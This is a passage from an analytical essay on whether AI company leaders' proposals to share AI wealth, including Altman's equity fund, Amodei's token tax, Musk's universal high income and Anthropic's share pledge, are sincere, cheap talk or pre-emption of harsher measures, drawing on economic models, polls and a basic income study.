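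Two politicians quickly gave Musk something specific to support. Representative Ro Khanna suggested that Musk start with the $3,000 check that Khanna and Sanders had proposed for families earning under $150,000, Common Dreams reported. Sanders asked how Musk would fund a high income for everyone while refusing to back a 5% tax on his $817 billion fortune, according to *Bernie Sanders Questions Elon Musk on Universal High Income*. That tax would take about $41 billion from Musk in its first year. Sanders expected it to raise $4.4 trillion from all billionaires over a decade, which would cover Rothstein's $12,000 payments for about a year and a half. The high income Musk has promised would therefore cost much more than the tax he won't support would raise.

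Altman and Amodei have been more specific, since each once said who would pay and at what rate. Amodei's more recent phrase, "relevant companies", is vague, but it is hard to read it as excluding Anthropic.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about timing. The leaders say that the dividends will come once AI has delivered its productivity gains. Noreena Hertz, an honorary professor at University College London's Policy Lab, argues that by then the owners will have locked in their wealth, and that people in that position "rarely volunteer to dilute themselves". She also asks who would pay in the many countries that have no large AI company to tax, a question that neither Altman's fund nor Amodei's token tax addresses.

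The two companies have spent some money as well as talking. Besides Anthropic's $350 million for research and fellowships, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million in May 2026 to help workers and communities and to test ways of sharing AI's gains, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Those sums are 0.035% and 0.025% of each company's estimated $1 trillion valuation at the time, so even a leader with no intention of sharing much could afford them.

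### Did Altman and Amodei retreat?

On June 5, 2026, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote on X that "Dario and Sam have begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss". He was commenting on Sanders's bill to give the public half of the big AI companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks opposed the bill but blamed AI executives' frightening talk for its appeal. He wasn't accusing them of faking their support for redistribution. But if the leaders support redistribution because they expect mass unemployment, retreating from that forecast also weakens their endorsement.

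The charge fits Altman fairly well. In May 2026 he told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact and was "delighted to be wrong". He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions*, contrasts this with a June 2025 podcast in which Altman said that "a lot of jobs will go away". But in the same podcast he said that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he didn't expect this to run out. In May 2026 he added that the risk might still materialize. He changed his mind about how soon the losses would come, and perhaps how large they would be, but he had not forecast a permanent end to work in the podcast.

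Amodei's case is weaker evidence for Sacks, because the remark that sounds like a reversal of his 2025 warning about entry-level jobs came with another warning. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands until it is everything people do, making them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he went on to say AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause "this big disruption". Later that month Chris Olah, one of his co-founders, said at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing labor on a very large scale. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasts Olah's remark with Altman's new optimism.

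Five days after Sacks's post, Amodei published an essay that said there was a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss. A footnote warned that AI might move too fast for job markets to recover in the usual ways. He also rejected the idea that the industry merely needed better marketing. He kept the warning but made it harder to check, because it no longer included the percentages or the one-to-five-year deadline of the 2025 version.

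There were honest reasons to revise the forecasts. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no significant change in occupational mix or length of unemployment for the jobs most exposed to AI. There were also commercial reasons, because both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. Tech Brew reports an MIT economist's theory that it is "simply bad business" to say your product will destroy the economy. An honest forecaster and a calculating one would both have sounded more cheerful in May 2026, so the change of tone is weak evidence of either man's motives.

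Sacks's complaint also counts against the claim that talk costs the leaders nothing. If he is right, their warnings helped make it popular to take half of their companies. But that cost reveals their intentions only if they foresaw it, and it came from predicting job losses rather than from endorsing redistribution.

### What a conditional promise is worth

A conditional promise can be credible. People trust home insurance, which pays only after a fire or a flood, because the contract defines the damage, sets the payout and can be enforced in court. It also makes sense to compensate people for losing their jobs only if they have lost them. But the leaders have only loosely defined the condition for keeping their promises.

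A rough formula shows why this matters:

expected payment = *p* × *q* × *X*

Here *p* is the probability that the job losses happen, *q* is the probability that, if they do, the people in charge agree that they have, and *X* is what the leader would then pay. If a leader promises $100 billion in the event that AI causes lasting mass unemployment, and *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, the expected payment is $40 billion. If the leader comes to believe that *p* is only 0.1, the expected payment falls to $8 billion, though the promise is unchanged. The public should use its own estimate of *p*, because Altman's optimism doesn't make workers any safer. But how much the leader expects to give up depends on the leader's estimate.

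The value of *q* is already in doubt. Rogelberg reports that technology companies laid off more than 115,000 people in the first five months of 2026, and that Meta, Amazon and Snap were among those that cited AI. But Sophia Velastegui, Microsoft's former chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any staff cut. A company that didn't want to pay could cite the Yale researchers, while a laid-off worker could cite the company's own announcement blaming AI.

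Anthropic's plan avoids some of this by using the unemployment rate, regardless of what caused the unemployment. But that rate counts only people who are looking for work. If 5 people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed, and ten more lose their jobs but eight of those give up looking, then 7 out of 92 are unemployed. That is 7.6%, still below Anthropic's 10% tier, even though more than a tenth of workers have lost their jobs. Anthropic acknowledges the problem on the company page accompanying Amodei's essay, and says that governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labor force participation.

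A promise without a date is also cheaper, because the leader can delay paying. If a leader can earn 10% a year on their money, a payment of $100 billion ten years from now costs about $39 billion today, and one due in twenty years costs about $15 billion. Delay doesn't reduce the cost of a promise to give a fixed percentage of a company's shares in the same way, because the shares grow along with the leader's other assets.

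### Has Altman learned or just moved on?

Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that he used to be excited about basic income but now preferred "universal basic wealth", and then that he didn't like the word "basic" either. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, traces his shift from there to "universal extreme wealth". In an *Atlantic* interview published in late April 2026, Altman wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Because "something else" could mean anything, it would be hard to show that he had gone back on this. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that private schemes like this could make citizens dependent on companies, and that real redistribution takes legislation and progressive taxes.

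But people should change their minds when they learn something, and Altman helped fund a study of basic income. *Musk’s ‘universal high income’ serves tech oligarchs more than workers* (Hamilton, 2026) puts his contribution at $14 million. The researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month and compared them with a group who received $50. *AI, universal basic income, and power* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2025) reports that the money helped with housing and groceries but didn't significantly improve people's health, education or quality of employment. Someone who had hoped cash would do more could reasonably look for an alternative.

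Altman's preference for ownership is also older than it looks, since his 2021 plan already gave citizens shares. That plan set a rate of 2.5%, but he no longer names one. What he learned from the study could explain a move from cash to equity, but it is harder to see how it could explain dropping the rate.

### Talk that others can use

An executive who proposes a tax on their own industry gives opponents a statement to quote against them. The day after Amodei's June essay appeared, Bloomberg Law published *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), which any legislator who wants such a tax can now quote to Anthropic's lobbyists. This is a good objection to the sceptics when the leader was specific, as Amodei was in 2025. It works much less well for Musk, whom Khanna and Sanders challenged without getting a specific commitment. Even for Amodei, the penalty for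 backtracking is only embarrassment, which a company might accept to avoid a tax worth billions.

Talk can also put a policy on the agenda. Axios reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Silicon Valley's own warnings about a "permanent underclass" when she called for new taxes on wealth and data centers. Representative Ilhan Omar, who has sponsored a bill for a basic income pilot, answered the billionaires with "Welcome on board". The leaders have made these ideas easier for others to propose, but that isn't evidence of their sincerity.

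One of Altman's proposals is harder for the sceptics to explain. Ma cites a report by the news site NOTUS that Altman first pitched government stakes in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders's bill. Because the pitch was private, it wasn't made to impress the public, though it may still have been good for OpenAI.

Wilkins argues in *Mass Appeal* that the leaders can't be acting in good faith because none of them will consider shutting the technology down. This goes too far, because someone can believe that AI will do more good than harm, or that rivals would build it anyway, and still want the winners to compensate the losers.

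### What the sceptics should expect

If the endorsements are cheap talk, the leaders will do nothing when a concrete, costly measure comes up, even under heavy public pressure. A leader trying to win acceptance would offer something once the pressure became dangerous, and a sincere one would back a workable measure without being pushed. The test is fair only if the measure resembles what the leader asked for and has a real chance of passing. Altman's refusal to support a 50% public stake is therefore weak evidence of cheap talk, since he had never proposed anything so large. Musk's refusal to back the 5% wealth tax is stronger evidence, because he wants the government to send large checks and has suggested no other tax to pay for them. The House bill to tax AI tokens or revenue is a better test of Amodei. Anthropic was silent when a reporter asked about the bill, as a sceptic would expect,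 though silence is not the same as opposing it.

The share offers of October 2026 are harder for this view to explain. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's stock grants and Anthropic's public fund are band-aids* dismisses them because they don't fix job loss or the other problems that AI causes. That objection is about whether the gifts are enough, and it would apply even if every share were delivered. A sceptic who doubts the givers' sincerity has to argue that the shares won't be delivered, or that the givers will hardly miss them. Musk wrote that in 2027 he would give one of his SpaceX shares to every child in America. Unlike his endorsement of a universal high income, this promise specifies a payer, an amount and a year, so by the end of 2027 anyone will be able to check whether he kept it.

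## The view that they are meant to win acceptance and avert harsher measures

People who read the endorsements this way accept that the shares promised in October 2026 may well reach the public. But they think the companies are giving up a little mainly to avoid losing a lot.

### Legitimacy and pre-emption

A company has legitimacy when people generally see its power and profits as proper by their society's norms. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three forms: pragmatic legitimacy, based on the audience's self-interest; moral legitimacy, based on its moral approval; and cognitive legitimacy, which a company has when people find it easy to understand and take it for granted. A yearly dividend from AI shares could provide all three. People who get a check want the company to prosper, as Altman noted in 2021. They may also think it right that the company shares its profits.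 After a few decades of checks, as in Alaska, the arrangement may seem normal.

Pre-emption has a narrower aim, which is to reduce the chance of a strict compulsory measure by offering a modest voluntary one. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this for pollution. Firms first decide how much to cut their pollution voluntarily. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law. The firms try to cut just enough that consumers no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

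Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to consumers and the campaign would cost them 30. They would come out 70 ahead, so they fight for it. If firms voluntarily do something worth 75 to consumers, the law would add only 25, and consumers stay home. If the campaign cost 120, consumers wouldn't fight in any case, and firms would have no reason to offer anything. If it cost 5, firms would have to offer more than 95 to prevent it, and they might as well take their chances with the law. (These numbers are invented, and the real model also lets voluntary cuts change how hard each side lobbies.)

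So we would expect firms to offer most when the public can organize, but only with some effort. This fits the history of the AI proposals fairly well. In 2021 hardly anyone was campaigning to tax AI companies, and Altman only wrote an essay. By the summer of 2026 a senator had written a bill to take half of the biggest companies, which saved the public much of the work of organizing, and OpenAI was discussing donated shares. If campaigning becomes easier still, modest gifts may stop working, and self-interested companies would have less reason to offer them.

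In the 1998 working version of their paper, Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that the government did not regulate at the time. American industry still cut its total releases of them by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the economists used as a measure of the threat of regulation. They adjusted statistically for the possibility that pollution drives people to join such groups. But managers in those states may themselves have cared more about pollution, so the pattern doesn't prove that fear of regulation caused the cuts.

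### Do modest measures weaken support for strict ones?

Pre-emption works only if the public responds to it. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this with experiments on the three groups that usually press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They reached the activists with help from Audubon, the bird conservation society. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programs, then measured how much participants still wanted the government to act. The experiments on voters covered six environmental issues.

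Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. This worked even on activists and officials, who know the subject and have seen companies make such offers before. In a Stanford business school article (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explained that firms may be trying to persuade people that they are solving the problem themselves, so that costly regulation looks unnecessary.

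The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. By that standard the AI companies have done badly, since Anthropic and Musk made separate offers on different terms. But *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies are creating a national structure to govern themselves. If they can agree on common rules, they could probably also agree on a common offer.

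Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) considered whether companies' adoption of practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry makes people think a law is unnecessary, or signals that the problem is serious enough to need one. In its two studies, news of such changes could increase support for a law, though the effect depended on people's politics. An AI company that gives 5% of its shares to the public concedes that the public has some claim to them, and voters might then ask why the figure is 5%.

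Both sets of experiments measured opinions about the environment, and a change in opinion may have little effect on the chance that Congress passes a law. The experiments make it plausible that a gift of shares could protect an AI company, but its leaders could not be sure that it would.

### Promises made under threat

Even if fear explains an offer, the public still needs to know whether the company will honor it once the fear has passed. The best-known work on this problem, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), examines why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poor people who would use it to tax them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927.

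They argue that the elite feared revolution and could not prevent it by promising to redistribute. A government of the rich can pay the poor while they are rioting, but it has no reason to keep paying once they go home. The poor know this, so they don't believe the promise. Giving them the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes themselves, even in quiet years.

A simplified version of the model shows when a promise is enough. Suppose the elite can pay the poor 10 a year, and everyone values a payment next year at 90% of the same payment today. In a democracy, the poor vote themselves 10 every year, which is worth 100 in total. A revolution would be worth 50 to them. If the elite stay in power, they pay 10 now and again only in years when the threat returns.

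- If it returns in 20% of years, the elite's promise is worth 10 now plus 20% of the remaining 90, or 28 in all. That is less than 50, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote.
- If it returns in 60% of years, the promise is worth 10 plus 54, or 64. The poor accept it and the elite keep their power.

Oddly, a well-organized working class makes the elite less likely to share power, because a threat that keeps returning makes the elite's promises of redistribution believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state.

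Acemoglu and Robinson also considered whether the elite's values had changed, an explanation that resembles the sincere reading of today's AI leaders. They thought this probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but that the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Other economists are less sure that threats explain so much. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, point to peaceful extensions of the vote, which are hard to explain with standard models. The commitment problem has held up well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed it at length when it awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, and used it to explain why institutions that harm most people can last so long.

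For AI companies, control over the payments is the equivalent of the vote. A company that promises to support a tax later can change its mind, so shares already transferred are much safer, and voting shares also give the public a say in what the company does next. The Sanders bill would give the government voting shares and board seats, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026). A company that offers money but resists giving up control behaves as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect of a threatened elite, though a sincere founder might also resist because they doubt that politicians would run the company well.

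### If workers lose their leverage

Workers can press for a share of the wealth partly because employers need them. If AI did most of their work, a strike would do much less damage, and workers would find it harder to enforce an earlier promise to share the wealth.

In the simplified model, automation makes the threat return less often, so promises are worth less. If it returned in only 5% of years, the promise in the example would be worth 14.5 rather than 64. Automation also makes an uprising or a general strike less likely to achieve anything, so the elite can prevent one with a smaller payment. If either were worth only 5 to the poor, a single payment of 5 would prevent it, and the elite could keep everything else.

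Workers should therefore ask for permanent rights while they still have leverage. Anthropic's plan instead delays basic income until unemployment is very high. Even if the payments make sense only once people have lost their jobs, a government could pass the law or set up the fund now.

The comparison with the nineteenth century is limited because the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model start without a vote, while American workers already have one and keep it if they lose their jobs. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once the elite have granted it. If that holds, unemployed voters could still tax AI companies in 2040, whatever the companies promised in 2026. Automation would weaken these voters more if it also gave the companies enough money and influence to block such a tax. Automation would also weaken people outside the United States, who can't vote on how the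 US government taxes American companies.

### How angry is the public?

The protective reading requires a threat that a sensible owner would pay to reduce. The most striking evidence of one comes from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), which surveyed 1,690 American adults from June 18 to 29, 2026. It reports that 69% supported a law requiring AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans. Verasight, a polling company founded by academic researchers, published the survey under its own name and lists no outside sponsor.

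The 69% figure comes from respondents whose question did not mention Sanders. Among those Verasight randomly assigned to see his name, support was 64%, also well above half. The stated margin of error of 2.8 points is for the whole sample. If each version went to half of the respondents, the margin for each would be about 4 points, so the 5-point gap could be due to chance.

Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* concluded that "America is onboard" if the poll is any indication. But people often agree to a proposal that seems to give them something for nothing, and may reconsider when they hear the case against it. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists some of the objections: the plan would violate property rights and discourage investment, the job-loss forecasts behind it are disputed, and the wording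 of a survey affects the answers. The survey also doesn't measure how much people care about the transfer, and someone who supports it in a questionnaire may never base a vote on it.

Verasight also asked why the companies propose rules for AI. Only 9% of respondents thought the proposals were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly for the companies' own benefit. The question was about regulation, not gifts of shares, but the answers suggest that the companies lack moral legitimacy and that many people would be just as suspicious of a gift. This distrust gives the companies a strong motive to seek goodwill by giving away shares, though the gifts may win them little of it.

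The threat also comes from the right. In June 2026 Donald Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and his government had already taken large holdings in companies such as Intel and US Steel (Zuckerman, 2026). In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman, who studies the internet and its effects on society, is wary of the idea and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

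A public stake could help with each. A government that owns shares loses money when it regulates the company harshly, and gains when it keeps Chinese rivals out of the market. If cash ran short, the government would find it harder to let the company fail while millions of citizens expected a dividend. The company could therefore get back some or all of the gift's value in favors from the public that received it, even if Congress had never considered taking half of any company.

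### What a selfish owner would pay

We can put a rough price on the insurance. Take an owner who cares only about money and fears that the government will take 50% of the company. The owner can give away 5% now, which would make the forced transfer less likely. The gift pays if

5% < 50% × (the fall in the probability of a forced transfer)

which means that the probability has to fall by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose the gift reduces it from 25% to 12%. For a company worth $1 trillion, the expected loss falls from $125 billion to $60 billion. The owners save $65 billion at a cost of $50 billion, so they come out $15 billion ahead without caring about the public at all. If the probability fell only from 25% to 20%, they would save $25 billion and be worse off for having given.

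The result depends on how large a loss the owner fears. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of that loss must fall for a gift to be worth its cost.

| Size of the gift | To avoid losing 50% | To avoid losing 20% | To avoid losing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 5% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 20 | 50 | Never pays |

The calculation assumes that a forced transfer would take half of the whole company on top of the gift. If it took half of what remained, a slightly smaller fall in the chance of a transfer would justify the gift. The calculation also ignores that most people will pay extra to avoid large losses, as they do when they buy home insurance. An owner who minds every halving of their wealth equally would give 5% of the company for a fall of about 7.4 points. Even without that aversion to loss, a fall of only 6 points would be enough if goodwill from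 the gift raised the company's value by 2%.

Even a $50 billion gift therefore doesn't prove sincerity, though a sincere owner might give just as much. Whether insurance explains the gift depends on how likely the harsher measure was. Someone who thinks the Sanders bill never had even a 10% chance of becoming law can't explain a 5% gift as insurance against that bill alone, because removing the whole risk would save less than the gift cost. They would have to count the other benefits too, or accept that generosity played some part.

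Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which is more than the bill would take from them. If they donate that much, fear of the bill can't be their main reason for pledging, though they might still have wanted a good reputation.

Purely selfish companies would also each rather wait for another to pay. If Anthropic gives away 5% and Congress loses interest in taking half of every large AI company, OpenAI gets the same protection for nothing. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms can pre-empt regulation in more situations when they coordinate their voluntary efforts, and joint action also did better in the experiments on voters and activists. Pre-emption therefore explains a gift by one company acting alone less well than a wish to improve that company's own reputation, perhaps before selling shares, or a sincere wish to give.

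### What the timing shows

Anthropic announced its 5% pledge in the same month that it filed to sell shares to the public. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reported that the company was preparing for a record-breaking listing while public reactions to AI grew more negative. OpenAI was also preparing to list when it discussed donating shares. Investors will pay less for a company if the government might take half of it, so owners who want a good price have a particular reason to calm the public before they sell.

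The timing also has a more innocent explanation. A company that plans to give away shares should do it before it lists, when the existing owners bear the cost and new investors know what they are buying. If it waited, it would be giving away part of what those investors had just paid for. A company could therefore easily choose the same timing whether it was acting out of sincerity or fear.

Altman proposed his equity fund more than five years before Sanders introduced his bill, and Amodei's token tax and OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund also came before it. The bill can't have caused any of these proposals, though general worry about a backlash could have influenced the later ones.

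In 2021 Altman wanted a compulsory yearly tax on every large company, but by June 2026 OpenAI was reportedly considering a donation. Pre-emption theory predicts that leaders will move from a strict measure for everyone to a modest voluntary one once the strict measure becomes a real possibility. Altman could reply that Congress never passed his tax and that a donation is the only thing OpenAI can do by itself. His early writing is good evidence that he believed in shared ownership in 2021, when he had less to gain by saying so, but much weaker evidence of why his company preferred a donation in 2026.

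### A selfish bargain can still be a good one

The public may benefit even if the companies are only protecting themselves. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, consumers who accept a voluntary measure can end up better off than if they had fought for a law. They remain free to fight, so if the measure doesn't weaken their position, they will accept it only when it is better than what they expect to win, after subtracting the cost of the campaign.

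This result assumes that the voluntary cuts are binding, which matters a great deal for the share pledges. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment can't easily go back, but a company can abandon a promise once the campaign against the company has broken up. The economists also warn that voluntary measures can leave pollution further from the best level for society than a law would.

Later work is less favorable to the public. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company that faces both activists and a government regulator. Without the regulator, the option to self-regulate helps the activists, who can boycott the company until it gives in. When there is a regulator, the company regulates itself to keep the government out, and having that option benefits it at the activists' expense. Dana and Nadler add that voluntary measures help only if the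 company carries them out, and that they may help less than a law would.

Historians and political scientists have had a similar argument about the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s that created Social Security and unemployment insurance. Peter Swenson argued that some large employers had business reasons to accept these programs. Companies that already paid pensions and decent wages were losing sales to cheaper rivals, and a compulsory system made the rivals pay too. He also argued that reformers designed the laws expecting these employers to come to support them. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson replied that Swenson confused what employers wanted with what they settled for. The Depression had greatly weakened business, and employers who backed a moderate bill may simply have feared a worse one.

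Retired and unemployed Americans got the money on either account, so the disagreement matters more for what the public should do next. If Swenson's reasoning applies to AI, some companies will want a compulsory tax because it binds their competitors, and legislators can look for allies among them. If Hacker and Pierson's reasoning applies, the companies will support redistribution only as long as they fear something worse, and the public should get the terms into law before that fear fades.

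## The view that they are sincere

In January 2016, Sam Altman advertised on Y Combinator's blog for someone to run a five-year study of basic income. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young technology firms, and a month earlier he had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab. Nobody in Congress was asking for half of his company at the time, so he can't have done this out of fear of a forced transfer.

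That study is the best evidence that any of these leaders took redistribution seriously before it was useful to them. The case for sincerity also includes a survey in which technology founders said they wanted higher taxes on the rich. It includes the leaders' own forecasts too, which imply they could share a great deal of wealth and hardly notice.

### Altman's test of basic income

Altman gave two reasons for basic income in his post *Basic Income* (Altman, 2016). One was a forecast that technology would eliminate traditional jobs while creating "massive new wealth", and that some national version of basic income would follow. The other was a moral argument that true equality of opportunity was impossible without a guaranteed income, and that in 50 years it would seem ridiculous to have used the fear of hunger to motivate people. The moral argument doesn't depend on how many jobs AI eliminates,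 so he could consistently keep it after softening his forecast in 2026.

He also listed the questions he wanted the study to answer, and several could have had embarrassing answers. He told BuzzFeed News, for *A Marxist Social Policy Is Gaining Ground In Silicon Valley*, that earlier studies were "not super relevant to the world in 2016".

More than 1,000 people applied to run the basic income project, and Altman announced in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016) that he had hired Elizabeth Rhodes, who had recently completed a doctorate in social work and political science. They planned a pilot in Oakland, California, with fewer than 100 people, according to Fortune (2016). The main study paid participants from November 2020 to October 2023. It was organized by OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that Altman founded, according to The 19th (2024).

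Participants received nearly $40 million over the three years, so Altman's reported $14 million covered at most a little over a third of the payments. The researchers also thank private donors and the US National Science Foundation. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* mentions a contribution from the National Institutes of Health.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois whose household incomes were at most three times the poverty line. They chose 1,000 of them at random to get $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 got $50 a month. Participants didn't have to do anything for the money, not even answer the researchers' questions. The average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment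 raised that by 40%. Because the selection was random, the researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the money.

Their results answer most of what Altman asked in 2016.

| Altman's question | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Do people sit around, or do they create new things? | They worked one to two hours less a week, and leisure grew more than any other use of their time. They showed more interest in starting a business, but the number who did so hardly changed. |
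| Are they happy and fulfilled? | They felt better in the first year, then no better than the control group. |
| Do they accomplish far more without the fear of going hungry? | They didn't find better jobs, and there was no significant increase in degrees. |
| Do they create more economic value than they receive? | Not judging by earnings. They earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group. |

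The share of people in the labor market also fell by 4.1 percentage points. Partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did, so for every dollar a household received, its other income fell by 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the money, mainly on everyday goods and services.

Vivalt and colleagues call the effect on work moderate and estimate that it would reduce tax revenue only a little, so a program like this would cost only slightly more than the payments themselves. But the results were easy to use against basic income. In *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Gerena (2024) complained that many reporters had concluded that a guaranteed income makes people "less productive". He runs a nonprofit that gives cash to poor families, so he had an interest in a more favorable reading, but he conceded that recipients worked slightly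 less.

Altman helped pay for a large randomized trial of basic income, and the researchers publicly registered their planned analyses beforehand, which would have made a bad result hard to bury. This is good evidence that he wanted to know whether basic income worked, because a donor who only wanted good publicity could have handed out the money without testing its effects.

It is weaker evidence that he would accept a large tax on OpenAI. The gift was small compared with what such a tax would take, and basic income was already fashionable in Silicon Valley in 2016. He also invested in technology companies, so it suited him to forecast that technology would soon create massive wealth.

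Altman now prefers ownership to cash because, as Rajan quotes him, people would feel part of something that is "going to compound and get more valuable over time". The study didn't test shares, so we can't tell from it whether he is right. A dividend is unearned income, like a monthly check, so people who received dividends might also work a little less.

The argument from early conviction applies mostly to Altman. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned basic income in one sentence of a 2017 speech. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, gave $3 million to basic income programs in American cities, but he doesn't run a large AI developer. Dario Amodei suggested his token tax in 2025, when Anthropic was already a large company. The stronger evidence for his sincerity is that he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though how strong it is depends on whether they keep the pledge.

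### What technology founders told researchers

David Broockman, who co-wrote the cash study, had earlier helped survey technology founders about redistribution. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports that survey, conducted in February 2017 among founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. The researchers contacted 4,245 people and got 691 replies, of which they used the 603 from US citizens and residents. Most of these respondents were millionaires, and a typical one ran a company of around 100 employees. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

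Most of the founders supported redistribution. About 76% supported higher taxes on people who make more than $250,000 a year, and 83% supported them on people who make more than $1 million. Most also favored universal healthcare, with 82% supporting it even if it meant raising taxes. Fewer than a quarter agreed with a description of libertarian philosophy, though many commentators had thought Silicon Valley was libertarian.

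But 82% of the founders thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. The founders gave an unusual answer when the researchers asked everyone to choose among four combined positions.

| Position | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the general public |
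|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programs | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Tax the wealthy for social programs, but don't regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly, but don't tax the wealthy for social programs | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

The last column is rough, because only about 70 people in the public sample were millionaires. Even so, no other group surveyed in 2017 gave the second answer a majority.

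To test whether founders dislike regulation because it costs them money, the researchers asked some people whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought it was fair for Uber and 96% thought it was fair for florists, in whom they presumably had no stake. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought it was unfair for florists.

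In 2018 the researchers also surveyed students at Stanford University. Of those majoring in computer science, 57% chose the founders' favorite position, compared with 39% of biology majors. So some people seem to hold these views before they have a company to protect. The exception was unions, which the computer science students viewed much as other Democrats did. This suggests founders dislike unions partly because they employ people. But the founders were almost as eager to weaken public-sector unions, which don't bargain with them.

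In *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (Gelfand, 2020), Malhotra summed up the founders' approach as letting markets operate and redistributing income "after the fact". A tax takes a share of a company's profit after its managers have made their decisions, while a union, a regulator or a government director on the board has a say in those decisions. Someone with the founders' views could therefore want to pay much higher taxes and still oppose all three without being a hypocrite.

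This fits Altman's reported refusal to support the Sanders plan, which would give the government votes and board seats as well as shares. It may also explain why AI leaders so often propose checks, accounts and funds. The founders preferred privately run social programs to government-run ones and tended to doubt that the government runs such programs well, and a check leaves officials little to manage. Anthropic fits this pattern less well, because it has said it would accept rules on how fast firms can displace workers.

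### Survey answers are free

Telling a researcher that you support higher taxes doesn't commit you to paying them, and people who like being asked about politics may be more likely to reply. Broockman and colleagues answered the first objection by pointing out that technology entrepreneurs gave most of their campaign donations to Democrats, who favor such taxes. That was a fair answer in 2018, but some of the richest have changed sides since. FlowingData (2025), summarizing a *Washington Post* analysis of the 100 wealthiest Americans, reports that many technology billionaires turned against the Biden administration's policing of their industry and backed Republicans in 2024. Most of the people who work for them didn't follow. Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, reports that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley voted against Donald Trump.

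The 2017 survey helps explain the switch. People who want both redistribution and light regulation have to choose when each party offers only one of them, and many of the richest chose light regulation. They may still have wanted redistribution, but apparently less than they wanted light regulation.

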